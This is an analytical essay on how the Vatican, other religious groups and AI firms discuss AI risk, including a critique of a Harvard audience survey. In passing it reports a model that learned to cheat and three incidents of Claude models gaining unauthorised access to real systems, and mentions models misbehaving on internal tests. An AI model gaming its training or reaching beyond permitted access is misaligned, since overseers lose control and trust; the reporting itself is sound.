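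The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026) lists the speeches in order. Fernández spoke about the letter's most theological passages, including the idea that human limits are part of being a person rather than a defect to remove. Rowlands set the letter within Catholic social teaching. Olah spoke next, followed by Lushombo, who discussed vulnerable workers and communities. Czerny compared the future of AI to a building site, whose outcome depends on human choices. The pope spoke last. The event was a series of speeches, and the Vatican's account mentions no debate between the speakers.

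Olah began by discussing the pressures on AI labs, "including Anthropic", and the need for critics outside them. He said that sincere intentions do not remove those pressures. In the text Anthropic published, he asks for people who "insist on safety". Angelus News also quotes those words, but the copy of the speech on the Vatican's website does not include them.

Olah then named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed: how the gains from AI can reach poor countries when a handful of rich ones develop it, what it would mean for people and families to flourish in a world full of AI models, and what these models are. On the last question, he said his team keeps finding things inside the models that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant.

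In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said, "We do not possess technical answers", and added that the Church did not seek to displace those who have them. He said the Church could offer "a wisdom concerning the human". He thanked Olah for coming and accepted what he called Olah's invitation to "walk together".

His main message was that AI "needs to be disarmed". He said he chose such a strong word because the moment needed words that attract attention. He compared the task to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He wanted to free AI from uses that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death" and, like nuclear energy, to put it at the service of everyone. He did not mean that people should dismantle AI, and he told his listeners not to fear it.

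In his speech, the pope asked for public control and moral judgment over all AI. "Disarm" is a good word for a headline, but someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that he was talking about military AI alone or that he wanted to abolish the technology.

### What a listener could have learned

The two speeches are short enough to check against the kinds of risk that an informed person should know about.

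| Subject | Leo XIV's address | Olah's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Algorithms can block access to healthcare, jobs and security because prejudice has tainted their data | Not mentioned |
| Mass job loss | Not mentioned, beyond a comparison with the industrial revolution | A "real possibility" at very large scale |
| Unequal gains | The future should not be for "a privileged few" | A few rich countries develop AI, and no mechanism exists for sharing the gains |
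| Weapons | Some are becoming too autonomous for people to govern effectively | Not mentioned |
| Scams, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control over AI in general | Not mentioned, apart from weapons | Not mentioned, though developers do not fully understand their models |
| Disagreement among experts about risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Pope Leo and Olah explained the causes of only a few of these risks. Leo said in half a sentence that bad data leads to unfair decisions, an explanation of discrimination that a listener could repeat. Olah explained why the benefits of AI may not spread. Leo's remark about autonomous weapons came closest to addressing loss of control, but he did not say why people would be unable to govern such weapons.

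At the Vatican, Olah did present half of the argument about loss of control. He said engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, but developers grow AI models out of an enormous body of human writing. It follows that developers may not know what they have made. He did not explain why a model might then act against its developers' wishes and be hard to correct, though he had described this vividly to The Atlantic a month earlier, in the story about the model that learned to cheat.

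The omission is defensible, because Olah had chosen questions for the Church, and a cardinal can contribute more to a debate about poverty than to one about training methods. The diplomats and theologians in the audience had also not come for a lecture on machine learning. But the event was less useful as public education about AI risk, because its most prominent expert did not mention the risk that most needs an expert to explain it.

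The encyclical covers more ground than the speeches. According to The Irish Times, Leo warns of the "social calamity" of mass unemployment, inequality if a few people keep control of the technology, discrimination by algorithms, and AI weapons that could lower "the moral threshold of conflict". He appears to want a binding international agreement, probably through the United Nations, but acknowledges that international cooperation is going badly. He also remarks that anything written about AI may soon be out of date. The National Catholic Reporter reports that he also calls for government regulation of AI companies.

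Two of those warnings come with a brief explanation: inequality grows because a few people control the technology, and war becomes easier to start because AI weapons weaken a moral restraint. In an article about the launch, Rowlands selects a different set of dangers from the letter: new dependencies, exclusions, manipulations and inequalities. She also says that Leo rejects both the belief that AI will save humanity by itself and the idea that people should despise human limits.

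In almost all of these cases, people use AI to do harm or allow the harm to happen, as when owners keep the profits or generals buy the weapons. Neither the account of the letter in The Irish Times nor Rowlands's article mentions a different kind of danger, loss of control, in which an AI system resists its own developers. Rowlands studied the text closely enough to help present it, so if she did not find that danger in it, most readers are unlikely to learn about it there.

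The Vatican had already discussed the idea in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from two of its departments. The note defines artificial general intelligence as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and reports the argument that such a system might one day reach "superintelligence". The encyclical appeared sixteen months after the note and eight months after the fraternity meeting's appeal. Anyone following the Vatican's work on AI could by then have met the word in both, though neither explained the reasoning behind it.

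The speakers' positions on whether AI can think or feel seem to conflict. *Antiqua et nova*, as quoted by The Irish Times, says that AI has the ability to perform tasks "but not the ability to think", and that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. Olah told the audience that his team finds "evidence of introspection" in AI models. These statements could both be true, since "functionally" leaves open whether a model feels anything. A state that mirrors fear may affect a model's behaviour much as fear affects a person's, without the model experiencing anything. But that distinction is hard to catch in a speech, and an argument between Olah and one of the theologians would have helped the audience far more than two uninterrupted statements.

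### Does the platform lend a company moral standing?

Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026) reports that some critics likened the invitation to giving Anthropic an award and a chance to raise its profile. Rowlands records a related worry that the Vatican was naive about "corporate capture" or was "privileging the voices of capital". Angelus News also mentions concerns. None of the three names a critic, so it is hard to tell who objected or how widespread the objection was.

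Some Catholics have voiced related doubts under their own names. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, who sat in the front row at the presentation, had told The Atlantic that he saw a "possibility" of technology companies manipulating the collaboration. He still thought the Church should keep talking with the companies and try to persuade them. Michael Hanby, a professor at the Catholic University of America, has a more basic objection to the Church's habit of calling AI a mere tool, arguing that AI shapes its users in ways they do not choose. He worries less about an apocalypse than about people letting chatbots replace their own thinking and friendships.

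An AI company benefits commercially from moral standing. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance, and the US government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The Atlantic reports that people then downloaded Claude in large numbers. Leo's invitation came a few months later, and the photographs show him shaking Olah's hand. Anthropic describes Olah's appearance as part of a company initiative to widen the conversation about AI.

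A Vatican official told reporters that there was only one place and that choosing one company did not mean rejecting the others. "You can't dialogue with everyone, you have to dialogue with one," the official said. This explains why there was a single guest, but not why the guest had to come from a company. Either Bengio or Russell could have explained AI risk without having a product to sell. Both work at universities and had helped to draft the fraternity meeting's appeal.

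McGuire's better reason for choosing Anthropic over its competitors was that, by his estimate, about 60 of the world's 100 or so specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, work there. He also recalled that during the conflict in Northern Ireland, people treated anyone who spoke to the enemy as an enemy, and said that peace had required such conversations. The technology companies, he said, "are building our future with or without us."

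That is a strong reason to talk to companies but a weaker reason to put one on a stage with the pope, because the Vatican had already been talking to them in private for a decade. McGuire is also not a neutral judge, since he contributed to Claude's constitution and hears from Anthropic about once a week.

Rowlands defends the public setting. She writes that the Vatican declares its position openly rather than claiming to be neutral, and that it does not believe the technology sector is neutral either. She expected controversy and thought it was fine. The important change for her was the move from closed conferences to a public argument that other people could join. She notes that Olah "did at least" agree that the industry needs such an argument.

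She is right that openness is an improvement. Anyone can read what Olah said in May and notice what he omitted, which outsiders can't do with what an executive told a bishop at the Minerva Dialogues. But openness mostly helps people who read the speeches, and someone who sees only the photograph may well take away only the endorsement.

Olah's own speech contains a partial remedy. He told the audience that commercial pressure and ambition influence every AI lab, including the one he helped found, which gives careful listeners a reason to discount what he says. The admission may have been candid, and it was also good publicity.

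It is less clear whether the Church can be the kind of critic Olah asked for. It does not sell AI and has no investors to satisfy. But it hopes to regain moral authority after years of scandal and decline, and The Atlantic points out that a pope who was too critical could endanger the Church's access to the industry. Critics also need to understand the technology, and the people who understand it best tend to be close to the companies. Tighe and McGuire, the two clergymen most involved in the Vatican's conversations with Silicon Valley, may be the Church's best-informed critics, but they are not independent, because both helped write the document that guides Anthropic's model.

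The Church also cannot control what its guests do next. On 30 July 2026, about two months after the presentation, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but they are a reason not to treat an invitation to the Vatican as proof of safety.

### What followed

The new AI commission held its first meeting on 17 June, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). The Vatican usually works slowly, and by 3 November the dicastery had added a talk to nuns in Chicago and a mission to Argentina to its AI news page, but no findings from the commission.

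In July, the Vatican hosted a larger public event, an assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports about 200 participants, including 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers, and says the gathering was presented as an outgrowth of the encyclical. It ended on 16 July with the signing of a declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

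This declaration explains risk better than the speeches in May did. Religion Watch summarises its account of how AI could make a nuclear crisis worse. AI built into nuclear systems may leave people too little time to judge, or take the judgment away from them. It can also enable cyberattacks on strategic infrastructure and feed information warfare, which destroys the shared facts that rival governments need to verify each other's actions and hold back. A reader could restate these causes and argue with them. The narrower subject probably helped, since "AI and nuclear weapons" is far easier to explain in a few pages than "AI".

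The effect on companies is disputed. Wachtel concluded in The Atlantic that Catholic thinkers seem to have real influence on some prominent developers, and the contributions to Claude's constitution support that. According to an article in The Times about an earlier warning from Leo on the power of a handful of AI companies, the Vatican's warnings have so far had no impact on what American technology leaders do. Both claims can be true, because a company can take a bishop's advice about its model's character and go on building at the same speed. McGuire believes the industry is willing to give up some profits to slow down and develop AI properly, but this is his opinion, and the treaty Leo wants does not exist.

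When discussing the public, the organisers have mostly talked about reach. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who attended the July assembly, explained the appeal of working with the Vatican: "I might reach a million people. But the Pope can reach 2 billion." That figure is well above the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, and it describes a pope's potential audience. The Vatican's account of the May presentation describes who attended and what they heard, but includes no survey of what they understood before or after.

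## Other religious and civic communities

Outside the Vatican, AI researchers and companies work with religious groups mainly to get advice on how AI models should behave, to teach congregations about AI, and to win support for new laws. A draft report by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) lists curricula, legislation and benchmarks for AI models among faith groups' best current practices.

Advice succeeds if it improves a model, teaching if people learn, and a campaign if politicians act. Advice and campaigns can therefore succeed without improving public understanding. For example, a rabbi's suggestion could improve a chatbot without any worshipper hearing about it, and a church could help pass a law that its members could not explain.

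### Advising companies

In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters for two days. *Can AI be a ‘child of God’?* (Currier, 2026) quotes The Washington Post's report that the guests came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, and had a private dinner with senior researchers.

Anthropic wanted advice on how Claude should respond to ethical questions too varied for fixed rules. The aim was to refine Claude's constitution, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Anthropic uses that document in training, partly by having the model criticise its own answers against the principles and revise them. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, understood that the company had given up on writing a rule for every case and wanted to give Claude a general disposition to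 behave well. Green said religions have been trying to do that with people for thousands of years.

The discussions also covered what moral duties people might have to Claude, a question on which Anthropic's own employees disagreed. One participant, quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, said some staff did not want to rule out such duties, while others present found that way of thinking unhelpful.

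*To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes one of the meetings using the account of Meghan Sullivan, the Notre Dame philosopher who has also attended the Minerva Dialogues. Anthropic staff began by explaining their models "in layman's terms". The guests then responded on subjects ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot for reading lessons. Sullivan found the company's engagement with religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies she had talked to. Neither Sullivan nor Anthropic mentions any check on how much of the opening explanation the guests understood.

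Anthropic then invited a wider group, including Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants, to a meeting in late April. By May the company had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. It planned to talk next to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and to move on to how AI is changing work and the distribution of power. Civic groups may have more to contribute on those subjects than on how Claude's character is formed.

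In the spring, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI joined religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that also works on extremism and human trafficking, organised the meeting, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In November, Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Launches Artificial Intelligence, Religion, and Ethics Initiative* (2026) announced a plan to bring AI developers together with scholars, students and religious leaders to examine the values that shape AI systems.

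Much of this happens in private. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) reports that leading pastors, rabbis and ministers in San Francisco met at a local university in late October to discuss AI and did not admit journalists. Privacy probably makes people more candid, but it also means congregations depend on what their clergy tell them.

### Did the advice change the models?

Religious advisers can influence what Anthropic writes, as Bishop Tighe and Father McGuire did when they contributed to Claude's constitution. It is harder to tell whether their advice changes how Claude behaves, though Anthropic has described one relevant experiment.

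Participants in a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A mentor can serve as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their own values. Anthropic's researchers tried to provide something similar for Claude by giving it a tool it could call during a task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used the tool just before consequential actions, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, the model misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

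This is the most direct evidence that the conversations have affected a model, but it is limited. In its post, Anthropic gives no figures and does not say that the customer version of Claude has the tool. The company is still working out how much the reminder helped and how much Claude benefited from stopping to reflect. Comparing the tool with one that returned a meaningless sentence would help, because Claude would get the same pause without the reminder. The idea came from scholars of neuroscience and character, so it is hard to say how much religion contributed to it.

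Green told Scientific American that everyone in his March meeting wanted to listen, but that they were left asking "what do we do with this information". He rejects the charge of "ethics washing", in which a company uses the moral seriousness of religion to improve its image. He thinks Anthropic is sincere and that religious thinkers would have noticed quickly if it weren't.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives are sincere. She suggests judging what companies do and noting the incentives their business model creates. That seems the better test, because Anthropic could be sincere and still not act on the advice. Véliz also worries that religious language about AI encourages a tribal mentality that is harder to reach with reason. If she is right, these partnerships could worsen public debate about AI risk even while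 improving the models.

### Which religions count?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. One difficulty is that moral traditions contradict each other. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in the New York roundtable, said that "religious communities see priorities differently" (Arab Times, 2026).

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, has a deeper objection. He told Fauria that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book. This view suits religions based on scripture, in practice mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Other faiths may not see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. A company that assumes it can extract moral principles from any religion and train a model on them risks favouring traditions that fit the rule-book view and distorting those that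 don't. A faith that consists largely of rites for ancestors, for example, would lose most of its content in a summary of its "values".

Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, adds that even the usual list of world religions is partly a Western invention. She says the people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not recognise them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, is more concerned about AI blending traditions. He says living traditions absorb outside ideas gradually and organically, whereas AI often "throws it all together" and makes sense of none of it.

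The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's May post, published five months before Fauria's article. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to align its models with any one tradition's worldview, and that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". It said it was looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms".

The interest in character answers part of Keane's objection, since people become good through practices and relationships as well as rules. The experiment with the reminder tool grew out of one such relationship, between a person and a mentor. But the reply is weaker on favouritism. The March summit was for Christians, and Anthropic does not list the groups it has consulted since, so outsiders can't check who was missing. A promise to treat all viewpoints equally also leaves the company to decide what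 the viewpoints are, the step Masuzawa questions.

Researchers have begun to measure how AI models treat religion. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) describes a test built by a group that includes Baylor, Brigham Young and Notre Dame. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that on ethics questions, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to friends, people expected the answer to bring in religion 45% of the time, but AI models did so 5% of the time.

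Those figures show that models often leave religion out when people expect it, but not whether they distort it. A model that added a Bible verse to every answer would score better on this measure but make Keane's problem worse. Still, researchers could repeat the test on later models to see whether the gap closes as companies consult more religious groups. Other changes in training would also affect the score.

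### Teaching congregations

The Christian and Muslim courses from AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) are for ordinary members of congregations. AI and Faith also advises technology companies, and its executive director, Greg Cootsona, took part in Anthropic's meetings. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (IST, 2025) argues that many communities trust their religious leaders more than almost anyone else, and that these leaders often want to talk about AI but lack good material.

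Each unit of a five-unit course combines technical basics with theological discussion. In March, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) listed the themes as AI's effects on knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of rapidly advancing systems. Under safety, the organisers included control and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. They also wanted to discuss the danger of placing too much hope in systems that people do not fully understand. The launch announcement mentioned persuasion and manipulation, which the organisers thought could harm faith communities disproportionately.

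As announced, the courses are better suited to teaching AI risk than the Vatican speeches were, because they include loss of control and give people several hours to discuss it. The themes do not include cyberattacks or biological weapons, though a group could raise them.

In the fifth unit, members decide how to apply what they have learned to a particular issue. AI and Faith and IST tell groups to expect members to choose different ways forward, which suggests that the course is not simply meant to recruit people to one policy. But the organisers want learning to lead to political action, and they planned a "civic engagement hub" to direct people to public comment and community consultations. They intend information to pass from experts to congregations, and from there to policymakers.

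The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supports the courses through a grant programme on involving more groups in AI policy. It also runs a Religions Initiative on how faith perspectives can inform responsible approaches to AI. The funding doesn't make the courses biased, but it is a reason to look closely at the balance of the material. A good evaluation would check whether participants could state the case that AI risk is exaggerated.

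The written guides matter a great deal because a volunteer with no technical background can lead the sessions. Facilitators of the Muslim course get a guide and slides, while the Christian course comes with a moderator's guide and videos that discuss ethical questions through scripture. If a participant asks whether an AI system could resist being switched off, a facilitator who knows little about AI has to find an answer in the guide, admit to not knowing, or guess.

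AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) collected feedback from the pilot groups and used it to help set the length of the sessions. They do not report testing what participants learned. The courses are new, and IST's *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* gave November 2026 as the planned publication date, so outside researchers have had little time to study them. The organisers could have measured learning during the pilots by testing each group at the first and last sessions, with a similar congregation that was waiting to start the course as a control group.

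The pilot sites would also have been an unusual sample. Most were near San Francisco, Seattle or Los Angeles, and the organisers chose these regions partly for their large technology industries. People there may know more about AI than people elsewhere. One site, the IMAN Center in Kirkland, Washington, also had a representative, Jawad Khaki, on the steering committee.

AI researchers have written for churches more directly. Young Christians doing AI research at universities wrote the Faraday Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Christian Thought and Practice*, a set of seven sessions for home groups. Each session has a Bible passage, an article of 400 to 500 words and discussion questions. One session is on AI and global cooperation, and another is on relating to artificial persons in everyday life. Articles this short leave little room for objections to the ideas they introduce.

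Religious leaders and technologists can also learn from each other in person. *AI & Religion*, a report from ICRD, an organisation that works on religion and diplomacy, collects participants' reflections from a multi-faith forum in November 2025. Participants worked through scenarios and planned what to do next, and the organisers deliberately used the language of faith leaders and addressed their practical concerns. Scenario exercises are a promising way to teach risk because people have to think about how one event leads to another. However, reflections gathered at the end of a forum cannot show how much people already knew when they arrived.

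### Campaigning for laws

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) has both talked to AI companies and lobbied Congress. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* describes a June 2025 letter in which several of its committee chairmen sent Congress ethical principles and policy recommendations. That November, the ethicist Paul Scherz briefed the bishops on AI in health care. According to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops receive briefing on artificial intelligence* (2025), Scherz explained that training data can be biased because it leaves people out. Early genomics studies, for instance, mostly used middle-class people of European descent. Bishops could repeat this explanation of bias in a sermon.

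On 16 September 2026 the Administrative Committee of the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), which acts as the conference's board of directors, met AI specialists and representatives of several technology firms. They discussed how companies could prevent misuse and guarantee human oversight, and how the Church could contribute to "the moral foundation of AI models", according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement does not name the firms or record what they said. More than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for safety guardrails on AI and for laws to protect children online. The committee also created a task force on AI, led by Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, which is in Silicon Valley.

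The bishops had sent Congress their recommendations more than a year before the meeting, and the pope had called for regulation in May. The companies may have added detail or urgency to a position the bishops already held, rather than persuading them to lobby. Nobody appears to have asked the bishops what they believed about AI before and after the meeting, which would have been a simple way to measure its effect.

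Cantú said people who ask what bishops know about technology are "right in saying we don't know much", but "we're learning quickly", in a video quoted in Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). He told the bishops' November meeting that the task force would help to lobby lawmakers, monitor AI's effects on jobs and speak up for workers. The task force also hopes to become a clearinghouse for AI literacy. Its three academic consultants include the bioethicist Charles Camosy, who says he mostly raises concerns about health care.

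The bishops' expertise is therefore strongest on how AI affects patients, workers and families, and a campaign on those subjects can draw on the Church's experience. Catholic hospitals, for example, treat more than one in seven patients in the United States each day. The bishops have no such experience with how AI systems might escape human control.

The conference's new investment guidelines could put direct pressure on companies. The conference says it will not invest in firms whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", and other Catholic institutions also use the guidelines. The wording leaves a lot to interpretation, so the guidelines' effect will depend on which companies investors exclude.

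Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'* reports that on 29 November the conference released a video in which Cantú and three other bishops discussed AI and shared views from the faithful in their dioceses. Bishops passing parishioners' views on to the public is rarer than expert briefings and closer to the dialogue model. Bishops can learn what worries people from these views, but a bishop's selection of them is no substitute for a survey.

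Catholic experts have also supported AI developers' calls for a slowdown. By late September, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) quotes Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs the company behind the Catholic AI service Magisterium AI, calling the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". It also quotes Green, who said that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and that others should greatly respect their judgment.

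Green is right that developers have knowledge outsiders lack. But whether to slow down also depends on how much risk a society should accept for the benefits, and developers have no special authority on that. They also have commercial interests and disagree among themselves. Critics who mainly defer to them cannot be the independent check that Olah asked for at the Vatican.

Green's roles show how small this field is. He took part in Anthropic's meetings, belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics and sits on the steering committee for the Christian and Muslim courses. A company's advisers, a church's experts and a course's overseers may sometimes be the same people, and when they are, their agreement about AI is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

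Protestants have campaigned too. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 calling on its members to help shape AI before it affects their churches and communities, the Arab Times reports. Evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about AI in 2025. The effect of any one of these efforts is hard to isolate because AI company employees, churches and campaign groups have all been asking for government action at about the same time. The president has also been hard to persuade. In September 2026, days after the Catholic bishops visited Congress, he told the UN General Assembly that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in".

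A campaign can also succeed without teaching its supporters much. Secure AI Now, a coalition that recruits faith leaders, tells pastors who feel they know too little that "you don't need to be a technologist". It says some members joined without knowing what an LLM (a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots) was, and that members learn together. The coalition has good reason to ask for so little, since pastors are busy and their moral views are worth hearing whatever they know about computers. Its regular digest takes five minutes a month to read, or an hour a year, compared with at least five hours for the Christian course.

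## What one talk, article or video changes

The best before-and-after evidence on a public talk about AI risk comes from a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that if anyone builds AI that surpasses human intelligence, everyone will die. Harvard's science division and library hosted the event with a bookshop. It resembled a joint appearance because an AI researcher made a case about risk at an institution the audience already knew, though no church took part.

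Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and helps run its science education, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human goals and values. Listeners therefore heard more disagreement than the Vatican's audience did in May, though no second expert was there to argue the opposing case in full.

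Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience just before and just after, using a code people scanned with their phones. Respondents estimated existential risk from AI by choosing one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares took the risk question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers but asked respondents to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could reasonably answer 60% to this version and 10% to the original.

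About 180 people came. Of these, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across both. Few were students, and the 89 included 13 retired people and only four undergraduates.

### Who moved, and how far

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

The median rose about three times as much as the mean, from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. Kestin and Soares put the 70% in their summary, but a few people crossing the 60% line may have been enough to produce that jump. The median is the 45th of the 89 ranked answers, and with bands this wide it can only move in steps of about 20 points. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net gain of about seven people.

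The bands also distort individual changes, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

People who had heard less about the subject moved more. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| How much they had already heard about AI as an existential risk | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
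|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all, and moved up.

Before the event, people gave similar estimates however much they had heard. Afterwards, those who had known least tended to give the highest estimates. A good argument could produce this pattern, because it should move people who are new to it and have little effect on those who took it into account years ago. But newcomers are also the least able to notice a missing objection, which would produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments.

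The groups are too small to settle it. The result for people who had heard "a little" depends on nine people, and the experts' downward movement depends on two. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the talk, so people who had just heard surprising arguments may have decided they had known less than they thought.

### Odds of 3,734 to 1

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. A reader could easily mistake this ratio for the odds that the talk worked.

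The calculation uses only the 35 people who changed band. If the event pushed people in no particular direction, each of the 35 was as likely to move down as up, and the probability of any one sequence of 29 rises and six falls is (1/2)^35, or about 1 in 34 billion. If each person instead had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up (about 83%), the probability of the same sequence is (29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6, or about 1 in 9.2 million, which is 3,734 times as high.

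Nobody predicted the 83%, however. It is the share that Kestin and Soares observed, and no other share would make their data more probable, which is why statisticians call it the best fit. Comparing it with a coin flip is like letting one gambler bet after the race. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets seven heads, which is quite ordinary, the same method favours a biased coin by 2.3 to 1. It can never favour the fair coin, because the best fit always does at least as well. For the self-described experts, the method gives 4 to 1 in favour of a downward trend because two people moved and both moved down. Two fair coins match half the time. (Kestin and Soares do call that evidence weak.)

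A fairer comparison specifies the rival hypothesis before looking at the data. One way is to assume that every share of upward moves, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely, and to average the probability of the data over all of them. The ratio then falls to about 588 to 1, less than a sixth of the published figure. That is still very strong evidence, so chance is a poor explanation for why more of the people who changed their answers moved up than down.

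Neither ratio measures how far people's answers moved or why. The calculation leaves out the 54 people whose answers did not change. The result would still be 3,734 if people had raised their answers to be polite.

### What the survey leaves open

The results leave out about 91 of the roughly 180 people in the room. If none of them changed their views, the mean shift for the whole audience would be 6.4 × 89/180, or about 3.2 points, which is half the published figure. That is a strong assumption, since some of them probably did change their views. But 40 people answered only the first survey, and people who left early or lost interest are less likely to have been persuaded than those who stayed to answer the second.

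Kestin and Soares had no control group, and politeness could explain their result. The organisers had told attendees that they would compare answers from before and after, and everyone had just heard a man argue for one of those answers for an hour. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, cannot remove it. Random indecision can't easily explain the result, because it would have moved people in both directions.

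Self-selection is easier to see. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement had little room to grow and reached 96%, although strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. A parish hall audience would include far more people with no particular interest in the subject. Their views might change more, as the newcomers' did at Harvard, or they might not pay attention.

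Another concern is that the two people on stage also wrote up the survey. One of them had a book to promote and leads an institute known for the view he was defending. They publish the wording of the questions and list self-selection, missing responses and social pressure among the study's limitations. They do not mention that the study had no control group, no second survey some weeks later and no test of what people knew. The last two omissions matter most here. Without a later survey, it is unclear whether an estimate that rose by 20 points at the event had fallen back by the weekend.

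### Does greater confidence show understanding?

Kestin and Soares argue that people were updating their beliefs. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident (correlation 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, since people who were merely unsettled by the talk would have become less sure.

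The increase in people's confidence is evidence against confusion but not against persuasion, because a charming speaker with a bad argument would also make them more confident.

Kestin co-wrote a study that provides some of the best evidence for doubting such feelings. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) randomly divided Harvard physics students into two groups. One group listened to a polished lecture, while the other tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Both used the same handouts and slides, and they swapped methods for the next topic. After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test.

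Among 149 students, those who had worked through the problems scored almost half a standard deviation higher on the test but felt they had learned less, by slightly more than half a standard deviation. Deslauriers and colleagues think that the students mistook the effort of solving problems for a sign that they were learning badly, and that a fluent lecture made everything seem clear. In *Lessons in learning* (Reuell, 2019), Kestin said that lecturers may be tempted to fold their material into a compelling story, especially when students seem to like it.

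A book talk is much more like the lecture than like the problem-solving class, but the comparison is inexact because the physics students rated their own learning, while the book audience rated their confidence in a probability. Confident listeners may still have learned something, but the physics study shows that researchers need a test to find out.

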